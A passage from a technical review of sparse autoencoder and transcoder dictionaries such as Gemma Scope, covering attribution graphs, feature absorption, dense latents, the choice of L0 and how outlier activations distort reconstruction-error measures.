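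The switch to the right city for California is good evidence that these latents represent a state and that later layers use it to choose a capital. But the multipliers are far from normal values, so the test doesn't show how much the model relies on this step when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcuts in Gemma 2 2B that lead straight from Dallas to Austin. The public graph uses Gemma Scope, but the intervention used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million latents that Hanna and colleagues had trained.

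Their second test did use Gemma Scope's transcoders. On the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", the graph had separate groups for basketball and for Spanish or other non-English text. Normally, Gemma continued in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". With the Spanish group set to −2 times its original activations throughout, Gemma wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed and the subject was still basketball, as expected from the graph, but this is a single sampled continuation.

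### Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Because the latents of a cross-layer transcoder write to later layers as well as their own, its prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from every layer $\ell'$ so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, f^{\,\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten graphs when a model repeats or strengthens a signal over several layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders for an 18-layer Anthropic model produced a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to latents in layer 1.

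For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues counted the latents needed to reach a given share of the total influence on the output. They used the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones, and a skip connection reduced the number for both types. The results are curves for a single prompt, so the typical size of the gain and how much it varies are unclear.

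Ameisen and colleagues give some figures for their 18-layer model, from pairs of graphs for the same prompt:

| Measure | Single-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Shorter paths can also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph had latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less accurate.

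The case for skip connections is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues trained several designs on GPT-2 small and scored them on 260 prompts. In single-layer transcoders, skip connections lowered reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score. They attribute this to skip connections also passing on errors from earlier layers, which improves the reconstruction without explaining anything. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, though less than cross-layer transcoders did. Gemma Scope 2 users therefore have reason to compare transcoders with and without skip connections on the prompts they are studying, instead of choosing the version with the lower FVU.

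End-to-end fine-tuning, which Google DeepMind applied to a few of its dictionaries, had a similar result on GPT-2 small. With every MLP replaced, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Errors and missing attention

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

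Adding the errors back also makes a graph look more complete than the transcoders are. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model without this correction, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, even with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers had excluded any that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

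An exact match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that a graph has the right mechanism. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the graph's influence scores. The predicted and actual directions of the whole pattern of change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the intervention, and the discrepancies grew over later layers.

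Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the first token. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that fires on the correct option. It didn't show the interesting step, how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

Methods that work with whole attention heads can find some of what is missing. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found three heads in Gemma 2 2B that mattered for questions about facts that change over time, but no such heads in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. The MLP in Gemma's layer 14 also mattered, but this method could not show which concepts in it were responsible. The two approaches therefore complement each other, and OpenMOSS has combined them by training sparse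 replacements for attention as well as MLPs. Neuronpedia offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including explanations of why a head attends to a particular token.

### One graph for each prompt

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of one run of a program. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task contain latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. The transcoders may have broken a single geometric structure into many pieces.

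Combining graphs is difficult because similar prompts can activate different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent that fired on all twelve. Graphs also leave out latents that were inactive because something suppressed them, unless the researcher adds them by hand.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) deals with this by collecting latents from many prompts and testing them on other prompts. It studies how models write, manage and read stored memories, mainly in Qwen3, and repeats the work on the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. The researchers used 70% of the prompts to select ten latents for each operation. On the remaining 30%, they compared ablating these latents with ablating random latents from the same layers.

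| Operation | Causal gap, Gemma 3 1B | Causal gap, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Read | 0.05 | 0.33 |

In the 1B model, the gap for managing memories was already 0.27. In Qwen3, too, management was detectable in smaller models than reading and writing were. The held-out prompts and random controls make this stronger evidence than a single graph with a single intervention. The evidence for an effect of scale within Gemma 3 comes from comparing only two model sizes.

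### The cost of wider and longer graphs

Making a graph takes little compute once the transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for Qwen3 0.6B to a minute or two for the 14B model. For Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory, which a free online notebook can provide.

Long prompts are harder to trace. If 50 latents fire per token in each of 26 layers, a prompt of 100 tokens has 130,000 active latents, and a full table of their effects on each other would have about 17 billion entries. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope's transcoders to judge whether generated code is correct, keeps at most 8,192 latents per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, a limit most real programming tasks would exceed.

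Training cross-layer transcoders costs far more. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the requirements for two Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

Most of the weights are in the extra decoder directions. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, each latent has an average of 13.5 decoder directions, and each direction has 2,304 numbers. Two million latents therefore need about 62 billion decoder weights, more than 20 times as many weights as the model has. The same calculation gives about 385 billion for the 9B model.

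Released transcoders also don't cover every use of a model. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders on text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 4B combines images and text, and its researchers trained their own transcoders on a dataset chosen for the purpose.

Circuit tracing may not need trained dictionaries at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from SAEs. On the subject–verb benchmark from Marks and colleagues, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues' earlier figure of 1,500 may have been so high partly because they counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed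 MLP neurons on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction. Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error, so transcoders are worth using only if they are easier to interpret.

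## Faults in individual latents

A dictionary is easier to read than raw neurons only if its latents mean roughly what they appear to mean. Users of the released dictionaries have found latents that don't fire where their label applies, latents that fire so often that no label seems to fit, and signs that many latents mix several concepts. All three problems depend partly on how sparse the dictionary is.

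### Absorption in the first-letter task

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named feature absorption and measured it in Gemma Scope. They studied the first letter of a word because the correct answer is known for every word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few completed examples followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", to which the answer is "D". They recorded the residual stream at the word in question, trained a linear probe for each letter, and found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe.

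No Gemma Scope dictionary performed as well as the probes. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

In a layer 3 dictionary with 16K latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a probe for S classifies that word correctly and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

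Chanin and colleagues then set latent 1085 to zero on "short", which greatly reduced Gemma's preference for the answer "S". When they removed the S direction from this latent beforehand, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the latent for "short" was supplying the information that the word starts with S.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards a silent latent

The earlier "Lily" example compared full absorption with none. A proof by Chanin and colleagues also covers the cases in between. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $h$ the direction for "short", again of length 1 and at right angles, so the activation is $s$ on "snake" and $s + h$ on "short". The dictionary has two latents, and $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption:

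$$e_1 = s - \delta h,\quad d_1 = s, \qquad\quad e_2 = h,\quad d_2 = h + \delta s$$

On "short", the first latent's activation is $(s - \delta h)\cdot(s + h) = 1 - \delta$ and the second's is 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)s + (h + \delta s) = s + h$, which is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1.

| | No absorption (δ = 0) | Half (δ = 0.5) | Full (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent on "snake" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
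| "Starts with S" latent on "short" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Short" latent on "short" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An L1 penalty grows with the sum of activations. If "short" makes up a share $p$ of tokens and other words starting with S make up a share $q$, the average sum is $(2-\delta)p + q$. This sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, and the reconstruction error does not increase, so training favors full absorption.

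This proof covers only the L1 penalty, but Gemma Scope used an L0 penalty. Half absorption doesn't reduce the L0 penalty, because both latents still fire. Full absorption reduces it by $\lambda$ on every occurrence of "short", because one fewer latent fires. In a TopK dictionary, full absorption leaves room for another latent to fire. Chanin and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that absorption also occurs with BatchTopK.

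Absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In one simulation, this happened 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. In another, where the general feature's strength varied, the general latent fired at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. A user who checks only whether a latent fires would miss this partial absorption.

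### How common absorption is

To calculate an absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues first found the latent or latents that together track a letter. This keeps ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents, and estimated how much each of the other latents contributed to Gemma's answer on those words. A word counted as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction partly matched the probe's. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

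Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries with 16K and 65K latents. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher absorption rates. The rates varied greatly between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The measure works only up to layer 17, because attention then moves the letter information to the end of the prompt.

Chanin and colleagues plot Gemma Scope's rates but don't list the numbers. As a rough guide, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65K latents on the same model. For the Llama results, Chanin and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on Llama 3.2 1B, so these results don't give a rate for Llama Scope.

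These rates probably understate absorption in this task, since they exclude partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing information. But first letters may be an extreme example, because every word has one and SAE dictionaries contain many single-word latents that can absorb it. The rate for a concept such as deception could be very different, and measuring it would require reliable labels.

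Absorption also affects interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and activating the latent for another. In the best dictionaries, this worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

### Remedies for absorption

Dictionaries with a higher L0 usually show less absorption, but their latents are more likely to fire on the wrong words. Matryoshka training is the best-tested change to the training method. It cut the absorption rate measured by Bussmann and colleagues from 0.49 to 0.05, but it reduced accuracy and made training slower.

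Some absorption remains, especially in very sparse dictionaries. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce it further by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...", which breaks up some of the word combinations that encourage absorption. The table shows their results for Matryoshka dictionaries with 4,096 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A higher absorption score means less absorption.

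| L0 | Absorption score, Matryoshka | Absorption score, with masking | Variance explained, Matryoshka | Variance explained, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 69.9% | 71.1% |

Masking helped at L0 values of 20 and 40 but made absorption slightly worse at 80 and 160. On Pythia-160M, it helped at all four levels. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a difference of a point or two may not mean much. More masking also makes reconstruction worse. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, masking half the tokens improved the absorption score from 88.5 to 89.6 but lowered the explained variance from 71.3% to 69.5%.

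Every dictionary in the experiment used Matryoshka training, so the results don't show how much that method contributed. The dictionaries are also only a quarter as wide as Gemma Scope's narrowest, and absorption increases with width. Users therefore can't use the scores to estimate absorption in Gemma Scope 2. Width and sparsity both made absorption worse in the first Gemma Scope, and Gemma Scope 2's widest and sparsest dictionaries combine the two.

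*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives treating each activation separately, which lets the same concept activate different latents in different examples. It adds a loss term that uses whole batches of activations and the angles between decoder directions to make the choice of latents more consistent. The paper reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

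### Latents that fire on many tokens

Dense latents are those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The examples that activate them most strongly often have no obvious theme. It was unclear whether these latents came from a flaw in training or represented something the model keeps active most of the time.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied Gemma Scope's 16K-latent residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Their figures imply that the last layer's dictionary has somewhat over 100 dense latents. These make up less than 1% of the dictionary but account for at least 10 of the latents active on an average token. The share of dense latents is fairly stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

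To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary on the last layer. They then removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left, which had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents either.

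This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in Gemma's activations. It doesn't show that Gemma uses the information, or that each latent matches one concept. The control matched only the number of latents removed, so the two removals may have taken away very different amounts of variance.

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent $i$:

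$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If two latents' encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.95, and so do their decoder directions, the score is about 0.90. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. This is probably because a latent's activation can't be negative. If a quantity in the model can be positive or negative, the dictionary needs one latent for each sign, and one of the two will fire on most tokens.

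### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six types, using an automatic test for each:

| Type | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text | Rank correlation with the distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic of a particular text | Steering moves the continuation to the expected topic in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
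| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Share of the encoder direction in those directions above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

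Some nullspace latents provide the most direct evidence that Gemma uses a signal. One pair in the last layer closely tracks entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy of Gemma's predictions. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the final normalization constant, which suggests that Gemma adjusts its confidence by changing the length of the residual stream vector. Removing other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so their role is unclear.

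The context-binding latents show why automatic labels can fail. One latent in layer 12 seemed to follow facts about a casino in one text and healthcare in another. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma with pairs of such latents and asked a language model which latent's examples the steered text resembled. For the pairs that steered most reliably, the model answered "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 53–80% of the time when they came from other texts. Such a latent may mark whatever topic is current, in which case a label based on many texts would describe none of them well. It could also represent an abstract property that nobody has identified.

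The six types cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the real signals may not match individual latents, because many combinations of directions can reconstruct the same set of signals about equally well. The title's claim that dense latents are features is therefore well supported for some of them but remains open for most.

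### What Gemma Scope 2 may have lost

Rajamanoharan helped develop the penalty that removed dense latents from Gemma Scope 2 and also coauthored the study by Sun and colleagues, which argues against treating these latents as mere training noise. Both the penalty and the argument can be reasonable, because removing latents can make a dictionary easier to use even if those latents are meaningful.

If Gemma 3 tracks position, topic and confidence as Gemma 2 does, its activations still contain these signals. The dictionary has to split each signal among several latents or leave it in the reconstruction error, where a user who looks only at latents would miss it. Someone studying how a model regulates its confidence could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from Gemma Scope 2's latents alone. McDougall and colleagues tested the suite's reconstruction, firing frequencies and interpretability, but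 not what happened to these signals.

The penalty also has an advantage, because removing dense latents makes room for the more specific concepts that most users are looking for. The 100 or so dense latents in Gemma 2 2B's last layer would by themselves use up a target L0 of 10. Sun and colleagues suggest giving dense signals a separate part of the dictionary, which could avoid this trade-off.

### How a low L0 can mix concepts

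*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of features the model has active at once. Below that value, the paper argues, training mixes the directions of different features. Developers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

The simplest simulation had five features at right angles. Each was active 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once, giving a true L0 of 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features also contained some of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlation was −0.4, they contained a negative amount of the first feature instead, and when it was zero, there was no mixing.

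Negative mixing could produce strange latents in a language model. Harry Potter rarely comes up in discussions of French poetry, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter direction. Steering with that latent would also push the model away from Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixing partly explains the poor steering results in AxBench, but they didn't test this.

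An example from their proof shows why mixing lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose features A and B each have strength 1 when present, and only one latent can fire at a time. The table compares a latent for A alone with one whose direction is proportional to 0.6A + 0.4B.

| Active features | Probability | Squared error, A alone | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
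| A and B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong in both cases, but it avoids the large error when both features are active. Two latents, one for A and the other for A + B, could eliminate the error. The latent for A would then not activate whenever B was present, which is absorption. A low L0 can therefore produce both absorption and mixing.

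The general version of the proof predicts positive mixing whenever more features are active than latents can fire, but in the simulations, mixing was negative for negatively correlated features and absent for uncorrelated ones. This mismatch may arise because the proof leaves out bias terms. A decoder bias can supply a feature's average contribution, so the latents have to represent only deviations from that average, which depend on the correlations between features.

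In a larger simulation, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, training at an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent, while training at an L0 of 18 caused some mixing but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions. The usual comparison of accuracy at equal L0 would therefore rank the correct dictionary lower. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope relied partly on such comparisons.

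### A test for the wrong L0

The correct directions of a real model's features are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. For a dictionary with $M$ latents, they therefore averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

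If two latents for unrelated features each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine similarity is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ instead of 0. In the simulations, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes on 16 latents also performed best near an L0 of 200 on the classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

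The test is more convincing because it agrees with the probing results, but it doesn't identify a precise L0. For layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single correct L0 for the whole dictionary.

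### Are the released dictionaries too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their L0 estimate of 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with the L0 values listed for dictionaries on Neuronpedia and in SAELens, most of which were below 100. They did not calculate $c_{\text{dec}}$ for the released dictionaries. By their estimate, Llama Scope's 50, Qwen-Scope's 50 and 100, and Gemma Scope 2's targets of 10 to 150 would all be too low.

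The comparison is only suggestive because the dictionaries differ in model, layer, site and width. In the simulations, narrower dictionaries had a lower correct L0 because they had fewer features to represent. An L0 estimated with 32,768 latents may therefore be too high for a dictionary with 16K latents and too low for one with 262K.

Lower L0 values did better on other tests. In the first-letter task, Gemma Scope's latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best value differed between letters. That task used a single latent for each letter, whereas the probing test combined 16, which may help dictionaries with more active latents. McDougall and colleagues found that L0 had little effect on automatic interpretability scores in Gemma Scope 2. Either mixing isn't severe at their settings or these scores don't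 detect it. The scores could miss mixing because a latent can fire on a clear theme while its decoder direction contains other features.

Increasing L0 after training has started may not repair a dictionary. In the simulation with a true L0 of 11, dictionaries that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 recovered the correct features. Those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents. Llama Scope's training also started with a high L0 but lowered it to 50, which by this argument would still have been too sparse.

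Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked well in simulations but needed a lot of tuning in real language models. For now, the practical option is to train dictionaries at several sparsity levels, or download them from a suite such as Gemma Scope, and test them on the intended task.

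## Reconstruction errors and use outside the training conditions

A dictionary leaves out part of a model's activity, even if every latent matches its label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 24 Gemma Scope dictionaries left 12% to 29% of the variance in Gemma 2's activations unexplained. The error can be much larger on tokens or texts unlike the training data, and a few extreme tokens can skew the average score enough to hide it.

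### How much of the error is predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of 329 dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They tested how well a linear function of the activation $x$ predicts the error $x - \hat{x}$.

Suppose the dictionary is missing a feature whose direction $g$ has length 1 and is at right angles to every direction in the dictionary. The reconstruction then leaves out $(g\cdot x)\,g$, which is a linear function of $x$, so a linear map can predict this error from $x$. Errors from thresholds are not linear. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.6 drops its feature completely at strength 0.5 and reconstructs it at strength 0.7.

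Engels and colleagues collected about 247,000 activations, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because dictionaries reconstruct those better. They fitted a matrix $B$ to predict the reconstruction error from the activation, using 150,000 of the activations, and tested it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for wider dictionaries and those with a higher L0. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were also about 10% shorter than the activations, which would make the error partly predictable. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so this shrinkage can't fully explain the result.

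The part that $B$ can't predict is the nonlinear error. As a share of the activation's variance, it is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}-Bx\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2} \approx \text{FVU}\times(1-R^2),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the error's variance that $B$ predicts. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this quantity stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the same pattern:

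| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Share of the error that is linear ($R^2$) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Linear error | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Widening the dictionary removes a third of the error here, and all of the error removed is linear. If the pattern continued at greater widths, no dictionary with the same L0 could get below an FVU of 0.12. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error. Greater width also reduced it somewhat at other layers, although Gemma Scope has too few dictionaries there to confirm this.

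Wide dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones. Multiplying a narrow dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted a wide dictionary's error well. A linear function of the activation also typically predicted 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error across tokens.

The makeup of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues suspected that it contains few features that a larger dictionary could learn. They took a dictionary with 16K latents whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE for the nonlinear half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear half, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic interpretability test. These differences support their suspicion but are too small to rule out learnable features in the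 nonlinear half.

A poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of the same number of latents. This lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Reconstructions from dictionaries at the preceding sites predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so using them might slightly reduce the error nodes in circuit graphs.

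### How outlier activations distort FVU

Language models produce extremely large activations on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Attention heads attend to these tokens by default. FVU sums squared errors and squared lengths, so one such token can outweigh many ordinary ones.

Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared length of 1 and a squared error of 0.3. One outlier has a squared length of 1,000 and a squared error of 1. Without subtracting the average activation, the overall ratio is

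$$\frac{99\times 0.3 + 1}{99\times 1 + 1{,}000} = \frac{30.7}{1{,}099} \approx 0.03.$$

The dictionary seems to miss 3% of the activity, but it misses 30% on every ordinary token. Subtracting the average activation wouldn't help much, since it lowers the denominator only from 1,099 to about 1,089 if the ordinary activations average to zero. Averaging the per-token ratios would give about 0.30, because each token would count equally.

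In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measure the problem by separating the direction of greatest variance from all the others. They call the FVU for the other directions content FVU. If the main direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

A dictionary usually reconstructs the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and content FVU is about $1/(1-w)$ times the ordinary FVU. This factor is 2 when $w = 0.5$ and 100 when $w = 0.99$. SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

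They then tested 44 released dictionaries: 24 from Gemma Scope, 12 from Gemma Scope 2, six from Llama Scope and two from OpenAI's suite for GPT-2. They also tested six from Qwen-Scope and one for a small Pythia model. The text came from Wikipedia, in passages of 128 tokens. For the Gemma and Llama suites, they left out start, end and padding tokens, as the makers had. The table shows some of the results.

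| Dictionary | L0 | FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2B, layer 12, 65K latents | 74 | 0.177 | 0.220 | 1.25 |
| Gemma Scope, 9B, layer 21, 131K latents | 58 | 0.175 | 0.272 | 1.56 |
| Llama Scope, layer 16, 131K latents | 35 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 1.02 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 1B, layer 13, 65K latents | 60 | 0.113 | 0.248 | 2.20 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 1B, layer 22, 65K latents | 62 | 0.171 | 0.232 | 1.36 |
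| Qwen-Scope, 8B, layer 18, all tokens | 100 | 0.149 | 15.7 | 105 |
| Qwen-Scope, 8B, layer 18, no extreme tokens | 100 | 0.277 | 0.283 | 1.03 |

Llama Scope and the GPT-2 suite are hardly affected. Gemma Scope is also hardly affected at the early and late layers tested, where the ratio was about 1.05, but its FVU understates the reconstruction error in the middle layers. The median ratio was 2.1 for the 12 Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries tested. These were all for Gemma 3 1B, so the ratio could differ for the larger models.

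FVU and content FVU can rank two dictionaries differently. By FVU, the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary at layer 13 looks much more accurate than the Gemma Scope dictionary in the first row, but by content FVU it is slightly less accurate. The comparison is rough because the language models differ and the newer dictionary uses fewer latents per token. Content FVU also ignores errors along the main direction, which the model uses to control attention.

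Qwen-Scope is an extreme case because its training left out activations with very large norms. On all tokens at layer 18, its content error was 15.7 times the content variance, far worse than always guessing the average. Including the extreme tokens made the reconstruction much worse but improved the ordinary FVU from 0.277 to 0.149 (lower is better). Removing about 0.8% of the tokens solved the problem. First tokens make up roughly the same share of 128-token passages.

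Anyone who replaces a Qwen model's activations with Qwen-Scope's reconstructions should therefore leave the extreme tokens unchanged. Delisle and Tan's experiment on Qwen2.5 7B shows the likely effect of replacing those tokens' activations too. Replacing every activation gave a loss of 2.50 with an SAE trained on all tokens and 2.87 with one trained without extreme activations.

Leaving out the first token reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stayed above 99%. Delisle and Tan propose removing the main direction before training an SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterward. This lowered content FVU by 34% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 1–5% in the other models.

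### Applying base-model dictionaries to chat models

Gemma Scope 2 has separate dictionaries for chat models, but users of the 2024 suites often have to apply a base model's dictionary to its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they trained dictionaries on the chat model, using ordinary documents placed between the markers that open a user's message and the model's reply. They then had the chat model write 1,024 replies and replaced its activations with reconstructions from each type of dictionary.

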